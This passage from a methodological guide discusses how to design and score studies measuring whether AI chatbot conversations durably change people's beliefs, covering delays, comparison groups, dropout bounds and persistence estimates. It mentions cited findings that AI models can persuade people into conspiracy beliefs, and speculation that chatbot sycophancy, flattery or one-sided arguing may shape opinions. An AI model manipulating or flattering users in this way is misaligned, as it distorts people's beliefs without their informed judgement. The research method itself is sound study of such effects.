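The cleanest solution is a separate group for each delay, so that each person takes only one test after the conversation. Maertens and colleagues did this in their climate experiment, but it took many participants. They recruited 2,657 people for seven groups, and dropout and exclusions left 1,825, or about 260 per group instead of the planned 328. A study with an AI group, a comparison group and three delays needs six groups instead of two. At 300 people per group, that means 1,800 sessions instead of 600, although the number of follow-up surveys stays the same. Researchers also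 cannot see how each person's belief changes from one delay to the next.

Even this design usually includes a survey before the conversation, which can draw participants' attention to the claims. Researchers could reduce this problem by mixing those claims with many others, or by skipping the first survey for a random subset of participants.

One cheaper compromise is to ask each participant about some of the discussed claims straight away and the others a month later, choosing at random which claims go where. Questions about one claim may still remind people of the rest of the conversation. Another is to give the immediate survey to a random half of the participants and the delayed survey to everyone. Researchers can then measure directly how much the first survey changes the later answers, but their estimate of the immediate effect is less precise. Trattner recommends a similar split for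 the test right after practice, because taking that test can itself teach people something.

### Assigned conversations and ordinary use

In most experiments on chatbots and belief, participants have one conversation on a subject the researchers picked. Everyone discusses similar claims, so the researchers know what to ask about later. But people may pay less attention to a subject they don't care about, or more because they know someone is studying them. In ordinary use, people ask about things they want to know, often several times, and then act on the answers.

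Mitchell and colleagues compare controlled trials with studies of natural use. Controlled trials can show what caused a change, but they usually last only weeks, and people who know that researchers are recording their chats may behave differently. Studies of natural use cover many more people and topics, but on their own they can't separate the effect of the AI from everything else in people's lives, and AI companies own most of the data. Mitchell and colleagues discuss simulated users as a third option, but a simulation can't show what real people remember or believe.

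Having people return for several conversations can bring a study closer to ordinary use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions, another's received summaries of them, and a third's received a profile based on a questionnaire. The researchers analysed data from 992 people who completed all five days.

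In all three groups, participants felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and rated it more competent and useful. Personalisation had no detectable effect on these changes. The researchers attribute them mainly to repeated exposure, but every group used a chatbot and answered the same questions each day. A group that had no chatbot, or used one only on the first and last days, would have helped show how much of the change came from the conversations.

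The trial also shows how hard it is to change only one thing about a chatbot. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. The chatbot with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, but it did have different instructions, which the researchers think may explain the result.

The trial lasted five days, but the researchers asked the final questions right after the last conversation, and asked about attitudes towards AI and other people rather than factual beliefs. The trial therefore shows how repeated use can change people, but not whether the changes last after they stop using the chatbot. The researchers also chose each day's topic, and they acknowledge that people using a chatbot for their own purposes might behave differently.

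In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that people had for their own reasons. Eight participants installed a browser extension for two weeks. When they used a chatbot for tasks such as shopping, travel or homework, the extension prompted them to rate the response. If they later opened an email that was on the same topic and shared enough words with the conversation, the extension prompted them to rate the response again. The researchers treated the email as a sign that the participant might have acted on the advice.

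The extension recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust ratings fell by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale between the two ratings, with 32 going down and 8 going up. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied.

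This study tests a method more than it provides evidence about chatbot users in general. Trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly, and it only just did so (*p* = 0.045). With five independent measures and no real changes, the chance that at least one would reach significance is about 23%. More than two thirds of the conversations were about homework, and the study had no comparison group. The extension also displayed the original response when participants gave their second rating, so they were reassessing a text in front of them rather than reporting what they remembered or believed. To measure retained belief, researchers would have to ask about the claims without showing the conversation.

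### Randomising a feature among consenting users

Researchers can combine natural use with random assignment by changing the AI that volunteers already use. In Agarwal and Sen's trial, participants searched for whatever they liked for two weeks, while a browser extension randomly determined what each person saw on Google. Agarwal and Sen say in a ProMarket article that more than 1,000 people installed the extension. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that each participant had a 36% chance of seeing the normal page, a 36% chance of having the AI Overviews hidden and a 28% chance of being sent to Google's conversational AI Mode.

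The trial measured searching and clicking, but researchers could use the same design to study belief. A developer could ask users for consent, give a random half of them a version of its chatbot that flags uncertain claims, and survey everyone a month later. It could use the conversation logs to find which claims the chatbot had made to each user, then ask about those claims and similar ones that hadn't come up. Both groups would need to answer the same questions so that their answers could be compared.

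Because users choose what to ask about, most will never ask about the subject researchers are studying. If the flags reduce false beliefs about food safety by 10 points among people who ask about it, but only 5% of users do, the average difference across all users is 0.5 points. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a 0.5-point difference would take about 400 times as many participants as detecting a 10-point difference.

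Looking only at users who asked about food safety would solve this, but it can bias the comparison. If the flags make careful people ask more questions, the two groups of askers will differ. A better method is to assign the version when a consenting user first sends a question on the subject, before any answer appears. Everyone in the study has then asked, and the version can't have affected whether they did. Each user should keep the same version for later questions on that subject.

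Linking logs to surveys also connects what people said to a chatbot with what they believe, which is sensitive. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built an extension that kept browsing records on the user's computer and asked for permission to share them only when it had found a relevant email. The request covered only the time between the conversation and the email. Three of the eight participants still wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages.

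### Outside sources and AI in the comparison group

Researchers can ask at the end of a study whether and where participants looked into the subject during the delay, but they shouldn't simply remove those who did, because the conversation may have been the reason they looked. If a chatbot's odd claim about chicken sends the woman to a food-safety website where she learns the truth, the correction is one of the conversation's effects. Removing her would make the chatbot appear more harmful than it was.

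The comparison group can also use AI. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they use AI daily. Participants assigned a textbook may therefore ask a chatbot about the same subject that evening, and some people in the AI group may never use the version they received.

If *a* is the share of the AI group that uses the AI for the subject, *b* is the share of the comparison group that does, and the AI changes the belief of each user by the same amount, then:

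measured effect = (*a* − *b*) × effect on a user

If the AI lowers belief in a false claim by 10 points, and 90% of the AI group and 30% of the comparison group use it, the measured effect is 0.6 × 10, or 6 points. Researchers who know both shares can divide 6 by 0.6 to recover the 10 points. This works only if group assignment affects beliefs solely through AI use, and if people in the two groups use similar AI systems. Detecting the smaller difference also requires almost three times as many participants.

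Telling the comparison group not to use AI would reduce the problem, but it would also make their month less like ordinary life. Whether that matters depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know how a chatbot affects someone's beliefs needs a comparison group that avoids chatbots as far as possible. A developer deciding whether to release a new version needs to know what it adds for people who already have other AI systems, and should let the comparison group use them.

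## Asking about beliefs and scoring the answers

Once researchers have chosen a comparison group and a delay, they have to decide which claims to ask about, how participants will answer and how to score their answers. Poor choices can make people who know nothing look misinformed, or hide a chatbot's effect because everyone already knew which claims were true.

### Choosing the claims

*A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) reports that the final test in these experiments usually contains equal numbers of statements participants have seen before and new ones. A delayed belief test can likewise contain equal numbers of claims participants discussed with the AI and new ones, with true and false claims of each kind.

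Researchers also need to record what the chatbot said about each claim discussed. If it tells one person that rinsing chicken is safe and warns another against it, their beliefs should move in opposite directions, and averaging the two changes could hide both effects. An accurate chatbot will assert few false claims, so most false claims that come up will be myths it corrected.

Trattner recommends that each claim have a documented answer based on good evidence, with a record of any disagreement. Answer keys can still be wrong. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* used 15 headlines that fact-checkers, health experts or science websites had judged false. After the study, the researchers realised that one, about bats being the source of the virus, was misleading or unverified rather than untrue. Removing it didn't change their results, but a single mistake could matter more in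 a test with only five false claims. Facts can also change during the delay, so researchers should check the key again before the later test.

Trattner also suggests rotating matched lists of claims. Half the participants could discuss list A and see list B only in the later test, while the other half do the reverse. A difference between discussed and new claims then can't come from one list being easier. Researchers also have to check that no new claim is a paraphrase of a discussed one.

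### When every conversation is different

If participants choose their own topics, researchers can't write all the claims in advance. They can instead build a claim from what each person says before the conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. A language model summarised each person's belief in a single statement, which the person rated from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI that argued against it. Participants also said whether the summary was accurate. In the second of the two experiments, the researchers excluded 88 people who said it was inaccurate.

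If the statement people rate includes their evidence, they may lower their rating after conceding one detail while still believing the theory. The researchers therefore left the evidence out for some participants. Belief fell by 13.3 points in this group and by 10.9 with the standard wording. When participants gave their first rating before explaining their evidence, belief fell by 10.3 points. Neither variation differed reliably from the standard procedure, but the comparisons could have missed differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points.

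Personalised statements are hard to compare because one person's may be much vaguer than another's. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) combined them with fixed questions. Participants rated their own statement and also the claim that there was a cover-up or conspiracy surrounding the attempted assassination of Donald Trump.

Neither kind of question covers claims that the chatbot introduces, but researchers can extract these from each transcript. Language models make this practical at scale, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* checked 466,769 claims from AI conversations. In *Just the Facts*, a model listed the specific factual claims in the AI's messages, excluding opinions, advice and general rhetoric, and found about 26 per conversation with the standard AI. That is too many for most surveys, so researchers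 would need a rule for choosing among them, such as drawing five at random from those with a clear answer.

Researchers need to ask the comparison group about the same claims. Suppose two people want to ask a chatbot about cooking chicken. Researchers randomly choose one to do so and have the other chat about travel. Weeks later, both answer questions about the claims in the first person's transcript. The second person's answers show what someone similar believes without having had that conversation.

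But users influence which claims come up. If the first person already thinks rinsing chicken makes it safer and asks about it, the claim enters the test because of that belief. The first person may then believe it more than the second person does, even if the chatbot had no effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing only claims the chatbot raised first, or by asking both people beforehand about a broad set of claims likely to come up.

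### True or false, a scale or a probability

A true-or-false question misses changes in how strongly people believe something. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of responses. In another 37.7%, they moved towards the AI's position without changing sides, either by becoming surer of a view they shared with it or less sure of one they didn't.

Participants in that study used a slider from 0 to 100 that they couldn't leave at 50, so people with no idea had to lean one way. A delayed test should allow 50. But a person who answers 50 may have found the evidence evenly balanced or may never have thought about the subject. Shen and colleagues used one slider for how much people believed a statement and another for how confident they were in that belief, which helps separate these two cases.

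Results from different scales aren't interchangeable. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 303 results from studies in which people rated the accuracy of news. The gap between ratings of true and false news was 0.37 standard deviations smaller in studies with two answer options than in studies with a four-point scale. The gap was also smaller with a six-point scale than with a four-point scale, so the number of options alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

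Some scoring methods require a probability, such as a 70% chance that a claim is true. Trattner warns that a slider running from "guessing" to "certain" doesn't automatically provide one. Someone who chooses 70 may mean "fairly sure" rather than "right seven times out of ten". Researchers who want probabilities should explain what the numbers mean, let participants practise and tell them how the scoring works.

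Participants also need a way to say they don't know. *Measurement Gap* cites an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% offered a "don't know" or "not sure" option and about half of the questions had only two choices. Both practices encourage guessing, and researchers may mistake wrong guesses for false beliefs. But leaving "don't know" answers out of the results can bias a comparison. If a conversation makes unsure people willing to answer, the AI group's average will include people whose counterparts were left out of the comparison group's average. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance to count "don't know" as 50% and reporting how often each group chose it.

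Even people who say they are certain may not hold a firm belief. *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham, 2023) asked Americans the same factual questions in two surveys. People who were 100% certain of a correct answer in the first survey gave it an average probability of about 0.95 in the second, while people who were 100% certain of a wrong answer gave it about 0.75. A second measure of belief within the same survey gave similar results, so people changing their minds between surveys doesn't explain the pattern. Graham concludes that many confident wrong answers are guesses based on related beliefs. For example, someone may reject a true claim about Trump because they think the media are always making up stories about him.

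Researchers could mistake this instability for forgetting in a delayed test. If they followed only the people who were certain of a false claim right after the conversation, average belief would probably fall even if nobody had forgotten. They should therefore compare everyone in the AI group with everyone in the comparison group. Training participants also helps. Graham had participants read four short stories about a person answering a question about the price of petrol, guess how certain the person was and then learn which answer fitted best. The exercise took 60 to 90 seconds and made wrong answers about 40% more stable.

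### Asking what people remember

For the claim about chicken, a delayed questionnaire could ask:

1. How likely is it that rinsing raw chicken makes it safer to eat? (0 to 100%, or "I don't know")
2. Had you come across this claim before today? (yes, no or not sure)
3. If so, where? (in the participant's own words, or "I don't remember")

Participants should answer the first question for every claim before they see the other two, because a reminder of the chatbot could change what they say they believe. Researchers still need to correct the answers about sources for guessing, as in the model that Zindulka and colleagues used.

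*Debriefing works* illustrates why belief and memory need separate questions. Participants in Ireland read two of four invented news stories about COVID-19, and the researchers then told them the stories were false. A week later, 1,547 of them answered questions about all four. They were more likely to report remembering the stories they had already read, which on its own could have made the correction look like a failure. But they rated those stories as less true than the new ones, at 18.9 out of 100 compared with 22.1.

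The researchers also asked where participants had come across each story. They counted the answer "social media" as a false memory, because the stories had never appeared there, but not "last survey", which could well be correct. One story was that drinking more than three cups of coffee a day protected people from severe symptoms. Of the people who had read it in the first session, 9.8% had a false memory of it, compared with 4.5% of those who hadn't.

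At the end, participants learned that all four stories were false and then said whether they remembered and believed each one. For the coffee story, the answers were:

| | Believed it | Didn't believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered it | 3.4% | 22.4% |
| Didn't remember it | 3.8% | 70.4% |

Psychologists call the answer in the top right a non-believed memory, like Piaget's memory of the kidnapping. In a chatbot study it can be a good result, because a woman who remembers the advice to rinse chicken and knows it is wrong can warn others. The 22.4% may be too high. The researchers had just told participants that the story was false, and this last question didn't ask where the memory came from, so some people may have been remembering the study itself.

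### Scoring the answers

Discernment is the average belief in true claims minus the average belief in false ones. The Brier score measures how far a person's probabilities are from the truth. For each claim, researchers take the probability the person gave, subtract 1 if the claim is true or 0 if it is false, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

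Suppose two people each judge one false claim and one true claim:

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the false claim | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to the true claim | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Discernment | −30 points | 0 points |
| Brier score | 0.485 | 0.25 |
| Expected score on a true-or-false test | 1 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 |

Person A's discernment is 60 − 90 = −30 points. Their Brier score is the average of (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, or 0.485. Person B gets 0.25 on each claim.

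Suppose person A believes two claims, one true and one false, and person B doesn't know whether either is true. On a true-or-false test, A would call both true and get one right, and B would guess and also get one right on average. Their scores wouldn't show that A is misled while B is only uninformed. A might act on the false claim without checking it, whereas B has a reason to look it up.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If someone thinks a claim has a probability *q* of being true but reports *p*, the score they should expect is:

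*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating or hedging therefore makes the expected score worse.

Neither score distinguishes gullible people from sceptical ones. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.9 to a true claim and 0.6 to a false one has a discernment of 30 points and a Brier score of 0.185. Someone who assigns 0.4 and 0.1 gets the same scores, although the first person believes too much and the second too little. Pfänder and Altay measured the tendency to believe or doubt separately and found that people were somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news (*d* = 0.32). Researchers should therefore also report average belief in true claims and in false claims.

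Two claims can illustrate the arithmetic, but they are too few to judge how accurate a person's probabilities are, because even someone whose probabilities are accurate will be wrong about one in ten of the claims they rate at 90%.

### Questions without an answer key

Opinions about policies, such as lowering the American corporate tax rate from 21% to 15%, can't be scored against an answer key. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing how opinions change after AI conversations with how they change after deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

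Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and chatbot design from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They then asked 4,088 Americans for their views on one group of proposals before and after chatting with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three quarters discussed the proposals, for an average of ten minutes, and the rest talked about travel.

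Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The association was statistically significant for questions about American politics (*p* = 0.02) and chatbots (*p* = 0.01), but not among people who had talked about travel.

The deliberative polls had also brought people's opinions closer together, but the AI conversations did not. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion (the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10) fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, although that rise wasn't reliably larger than the change in the travel group (*p* = 0.07).

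The argument for this standard is that people who disagree about taxes can still agree on a fair way to reconsider their views, so nobody has to decide in advance which way opinions should move. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the experts and the briefing materials, and that the ideal comes from Western liberal democracy. They also note that old polls go out of date, which is why they left out immigration. Finally, they acknowledge that an AI could inform people better than a deliberative poll and still score worse because it moved them in a different direction.

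A deeper problem is that the polls' authority comes from how participants change their minds, while the benchmark compares only the results. A chatbot could produce the same average changes through flattery or one-sided arguments that happened to favour the same proposals. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may differ, and they suggest that sycophancy may be why the conversations didn't reduce polarisation, though they didn't test this. A correlation also ignores the overall size of the changes, so a chatbot that moved everyone three times as far in the same directions would get the same score.

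The evidence that discussing the proposals caused the match is also weaker than it looks. The travel group was about a third the size of the discussion group, so its averages were less precise. Finding an association in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the two associations differ.

If a chatbot moved opinions in the opposite direction from the deliberative polls on many proposals, researchers would have good reason to read the conversations. But a match with the polls is weak evidence that the chatbot persuaded people fairly. Hewitt and colleagues also measured opinions only right after the chat.

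### How answers can mislead

**Guessing what the researcher wants.** Participants may report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one. In *Just the Facts*, when Costello and colleagues told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, not reliably different from the usual 10.9. When the AI called the theory false but had instructions not to use evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. These participants could guess the aim just as easily, so wanting to please the researchers probably explains only a small part of the usual effect.

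A change in answers to new claims is a warning sign in a delayed test. If belief falls equally for true and false claims, participants have probably become suspicious of the survey rather than better at judging claims. Researchers can also ask at the end what participants thought the study was about, and check whether the effect appears only among those who guessed correctly.

**Looking answers up.** Someone who looks up a claim during the later test is no longer answering unaided. Graham asked participants to promise not to cheat and, in one survey, included an obscure question that few people could answer without searching, so a correct answer suggests cheating. *Debriefing works* asked participants whether they had used a search engine and excluded those who admitted it. Participants can also have a chatbot write their answers, so Costello and colleagues used a language model to screen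 written responses for text that looked AI-generated.

Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey states. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, randomly gave participants in the United States and China either a claim or its opposite, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" or "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". They found that this tendency inflated estimates of false beliefs by up to 50% and also affected answers given as probabilities.

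The same method can correct the bias. Suppose 40% of one group agree with the statement "Rinsing chicken makes it safer," while 26% of another group disagree with "Rinsing chicken does not make it safer." If the tendency to agree is equally strong for both wordings, it raises the first figure by as much as it lowers the second. The best estimate of the share who hold the belief is then the average, 33%, and the bias is 7 points.

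A comparison group doesn't always remove the bias toward agreeing, because people may be more likely to agree when they are unsure. If a chatbot teaches people the right answer, they stop agreeing by default, while the comparison group keeps doing so. The chatbot then appears to correct more false beliefs than people held.

**Insincere answers.** People may give an answer to support their political side, or click at random to finish quickly. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* found that one of the patterns Hill and Roberts reported came from inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and that attention checks didn't fully solve the problem. One sign of such respondents is that they agree with a claim at one point in the survey and with its opposite at another.

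Paying people for correct answers can encourage honesty. In some of Graham's surveys, participants chose between winning a prize if their answer was correct and winning it with a stated probability. Someone who bets on their answer when the alternative is an 8 in 10 chance of winning, but not when it is a 9 in 10 chance, is between 80% and 90% sure. If answers change when money is at stake, the unpaid ones were probably not entirely sincere. Carlson and Hill, in *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs*, also asked for probabilities and paid small amounts for accuracy. But payment gives people a reason to look answers up, so researchers who pay need stronger checks for cheating.

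Another check is to ask what people would say in public. In one experiment in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants wrote an imaginary social media post before talking with an AI, rated how likely they were to share it, and rated the same post again after the conversation. If someone's stated belief falls but they would still share the original post, the change in belief may not be sincere.

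**Claims that are too easy or too hard.** If 96% of the comparison group already know that undercooked chicken can make people ill, a chatbot can't raise the figure by more than 4 points. Similarly, if almost nobody gets a claim right, the test can't show much harm. Trattner recommends trying out the claims first, and those with average answers close to 0 or 100 can then be replaced. Dropping the easy claims makes the test more sensitive, but the scores no longer estimate how much people know about the subject as a whole.

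## Handling dropouts, estimating persistence and correcting false beliefs afterwards

Some participants never come back for the delayed belief test. Those who do may care more about the subject, remember more, or like the AI better than those who don't. Comparing only the people who returned can therefore mislead, even if researchers assigned everyone at random.

### What missing people can hide

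Suppose researchers randomly assign 800 people to find out how to cook chicken safely, half by asking a chatbot and half by searching the web. Four weeks later, they ask everyone whether rinsing raw chicken makes it safer to eat:

| | AI group | Search group |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 400 | 400 |
| People who returned | 320 | 280 |
| Returned and held the false belief | 96 | 56 |
| Share of those who returned | 30% | 20% |
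| Lowest possible share of all 400 | 24% | 14% |
| Highest possible share of all 400 | 44% | 44% |

Among the people who returned, the false belief was 10 points more common in the AI group, with a 95% range of about 3 to 17 points to allow for chance. That range doesn't account for the 200 missing people, whose beliefs are unknown. If all 120 people missing from the search group hold the false belief and none of the 80 missing from the AI group do, the rates among everyone assigned are 24% in the AI group and 44% in the search group, a difference of −20 points. In the opposite case, they are 44% and 14%, a difference of +30 points. Without assumptions about the missing people, we can't tell from the trial which group ended up with the higher rate of false belief.

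This range is 50 points wide, the sum of the two dropout rates (20% and 30%). Recruiting more people doesn't narrow it. With 4,000 people per group and the same dropout rates, it would still run from −20 to +30.

Trattner recommends estimating the effect on everyone the researchers assigned, including those who never returned, and reporting how many came back in each group. Dropout can distort the comparison even when return rates are similar, since one group could lose mostly sceptics and the other mostly believers. Excluding people after the conversation, for example for failing an attention check, can cause the same problem.

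A conversation can cause people to drop out. In the first experiment in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, an AI argued against conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump. Thirty-two people in this group quit before the end of the session, compared with three of those who discussed cats and dogs with an AI and none of those who read a list of facts. The AI group was only about twice as large as each of the others, so its size doesn't explain the gap. The researchers kept the people who quit in the analysis by assuming that their beliefs had not changed.

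### Narrowing the range

The surest way to narrow the range is to get more people to return, by sending reminders, keeping the later survey short and paying people to complete it. If 95% of each group in the invented trial had returned, with the same shares holding the false belief, the worst-case range would have been 4.5 to 14.5 points. The false belief would then have been more common in the AI group, whatever the missing people believed.

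Return rates vary widely even after a week or so. In Trattner's study of fact-checking tools, 86% of participants came back. In two of the three experiments on partisan news in *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), only 39% and 54% of participants returned a week later.

To plan for dropout, researchers can divide the number of answers they need by the return rate they expect. To get 320 delayed answers per group, they need to recruit 400 people per group if 80% return, 458 if 70% do and 821 if 39% do. Trattner notes that the actual number of answers may differ from this estimate, and that the return rate should come from a pilot or a closely matched study. Recruiting more people makes the results more precise, but it doesn't remove any bias caused by who drops out.

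Researchers can also adjust for dropouts by weighting the people who return. Suppose the search group contained 200 younger and 200 older people. Of the younger people, 100 returned, 30 of them with the false belief. Of the older people, 180 returned, 26 of them with the false belief. Weighting counts each younger person who returned as two people and each older person as about 1.1, which raises the estimated share with the false belief from 20% to 22%. If age made no difference to who returned in the AI group, the gap between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 8. Weighting corrects only for characteristics that researchers measured, so it wouldn't help if people stayed away because they had lost interest in food safety.

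Another method, Lee bounds, uses the gap between the two return rates. In the invented trial, the AI group's return rate was 10 points higher. Suppose that using the chatbot encouraged some people to return who would not have done so after a web search, and discouraged nobody. Then 40 of the 320 people who returned in the AI group are extra, and researchers can recalculate the result without them. If all 40 held the false belief, 56 of the remaining 280 do, or 20%, and the difference disappears. If none did, 96 of the 280 do, or 34%, and the difference is 14 points. The range is now 0 to 14 points instead of −20 to +30, but it covers only people who would have returned from either group, and it assumes that the chatbot discouraged nobody from returning.

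The second experiment in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold* used both weighting and Lee bounds to account for dropouts. An AI argued against conspiracy theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and 85.7% of the AI group and 81.6% of the comparison groups returned a month later. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the AI group, but weighting reduced the difference to 2.3 points, which could have been due to chance. Lee bounds put the reduction between 1.1 and 5.7 points. Allowing for chance as well widened the range, from a reduction of 9.7 points to an increase of 3.0.

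A sensitivity analysis shows what would have to be true of the missing people to overturn a result. Let *x* be the share of people missing from the AI group who hold the false belief, and *y* the same share for the search group. The difference across all 800 people, in percentage points, is:

10 + 20*x* − 30*y*

If the people missing from the AI group resemble those who returned, *x* is 0.3, and the difference falls to zero only if *y* is about 0.53. About 53% of the missing searchers would therefore have to hold the false belief, compared with 20% of the searchers who returned. Readers can judge whether that is plausible.

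Researchers usually have everyone's answers from right after the conversation, which can help them judge whether dropouts are biasing the follow-up results. In the experiment on the Trump shooting, the AI reduced belief by 9.1 points among people who later returned and by 4.6 points among those who didn't. The difference could have been due to chance. If it was real, a follow-up of those who returned would overstate the lasting effect, because the AI had initially persuaded them more.

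### Why persistence ratios are uncertain

Suppose participants in the invented trial also rated the claim from 0 to 100. Compared with searching, the chatbot raised belief by 12 points at first and by 5 points after four weeks, a persistence ratio of 42%. If the delayed effect has a standard error of 3 points (a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance from sample to sample), its 95% range is:

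5 ± 1.96 × 3 = −0.9 to 10.9

Dividing these limits by 12 gives persistence ratios from −7% to 91%. The trial therefore can't distinguish an effect that vanished from one that lasted almost completely. Researchers would need about six times as many participants to narrow the range to 20 points either side of 42%.

This calculation treats the 12 as exact, but it is also an estimate. If it has a standard error of 2.6 and its error is unrelated to that of the delayed effect, the upper limit rises to about 109%. The two errors are usually related because the same people take both tests, which can narrow the range. Researchers can account for this relationship by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from their participants and recalculating the ratio each time. They should also calculate both effects from the same people, because dividing a delayed effect among those who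 returned by an immediate effect among everyone can make persistence look higher or lower than it was.

The experiments by Baum and colleagues show how much the ratio can vary. In one, an article presented as Fox News shifted attitudes to marijuana by 0.139 points on the researchers' scale at first and 0.217 points about two weeks later. The resulting ratio of 156% could reflect a sleeper effect, but the data are also compatible with a large decline, because the 95% range was 0.004 to 0.274 for the immediate effect and 0.070 to 0.365 for the delayed one. Participants had also chosen another article to read between the two measurements. In a later experiment, on breaking up technology companies, the effect of a Fox article was near zero after a week.

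The delayed effect itself, with its range, is a safer main result, especially when the immediate effect is small.

### Predicting later beliefs from immediate changes

A small delayed effect is hard to detect by comparing groups, so some researchers also test whether the people who changed most during a conversation still differ later. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, developed this carry-forward analysis for a study in which AI systems argued for election candidates. The researchers who studied the Kirk conspiracy theories used it in 2026. It fits this equation to everyone who returned:

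later change = *b* × immediate change + *c* × first rating + error

Both changes are measured from the first rating, and *b* is the share of the immediate change that remains. Suppose two people start at 70, and after the conversation one has dropped 30 points and the other 10. If *b* is 0.2, the analysis predicts they will be 4 points apart at the follow-up.

The method is more precise because it uses differences between people within each group, which are often much larger than the difference between the group averages. In the Kirk experiment, the group comparison could reliably detect only effects of 4.6 points or more on belief in other conspiracy theories. Among people with complete data, its 95% range ran from a 5.5-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase. Multiplying the immediate effect by the share that carried forward gave a narrower range, a reduction of 0.3 to 2.1 points.

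That precision depends on the strong assumption that, among people with the same first rating, nothing else influences both the rating right after the conversation and the later one. The assumption is needed because the researchers randomly assigned the conversations, but not how much each person changed. Someone who was already losing faith in conspiracy theories, for example, might be easier to persuade and also believe less a month later, even if the conversation had no lasting effect. The researchers think such influences are unlikely because only minutes separated the first two ratings, but they still describe the results as suggestive.

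Random error in people's ratings can also look like a lasting change in belief. Suppose someone whose belief stays at 60 happens to answer 80 at first and 60 both times afterwards. The immediate and later changes are both −20, so the change appears to have lasted completely. Lin and colleagues include the first rating in the equation to guard against this, but it only partly works. If stable belief accounts for 80% of the variation in people's ratings and random error for the rest, *b* would still be 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 44%, in a group where nobody's belief had changed.

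Researchers can check for this problem by analyzing the comparison group separately, since the AI caused little change there. In the Kirk experiment, the share carried forward to other popular conspiracy theories was 19% in the AI group and 20% in the comparison groups, although the 20% figure was imprecise. The researchers expected similar figures because they think belief changes last to some extent whatever causes them. But random error in the ratings would also produce similar figures, so comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence of what a conversation caused.

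The researchers also checked whether dropout had inflated the results. When they assumed that every change had disappeared among people who didn't return, the share carried forward fell only from 19% to 18%.

### When a trial finds no difference

Suppose the invented trial also measures beliefs about a second claim, and the false belief is 2 points more common in the AI group, with a standard error of 3.5. The 95% range is −5 to 9 points, so the trial hasn't detected a difference.

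That doesn't make the groups equivalent. If the researchers set limits of ±5 points in advance, the standard equivalence test requires the whole 90% range to lie within them. Here it runs from −4 to 8, so the trial has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. Trattner's own comparison of two fact-checking tools had the same result.

The test uses a 90% range because it checks two limits, each with a 5% risk of error. It usually needs far more people than a test for a difference. Researchers need about 290 returning participants per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 30% and 20%, but about 1,100 per group for the same chance of showing that two groups, both at 20%, differ by less than 5 points.

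Researchers can also report the largest difference consistent with their data and let readers decide whether it matters. Costello and colleagues did this when they compared an AI that argued for conspiracy theories with one that argued against them. In their first experiment, the sizes of the two effects differed by 1.5 points, with a 95% range of −1.0 to 4.0. The data are therefore evidence against a difference of more than about 4 points in either direction.

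### Asking each person about several claims

Asking each person about several claims provides less information than the same number of answers from different people, because someone who believes one false claim is more likely to believe another. If 600 people each judge ten claims, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 6,000 answers carry about as much information as 6,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or roughly 1,600, independent ones. An analysis that treats all 6,000 as independent will make the results look too certain.

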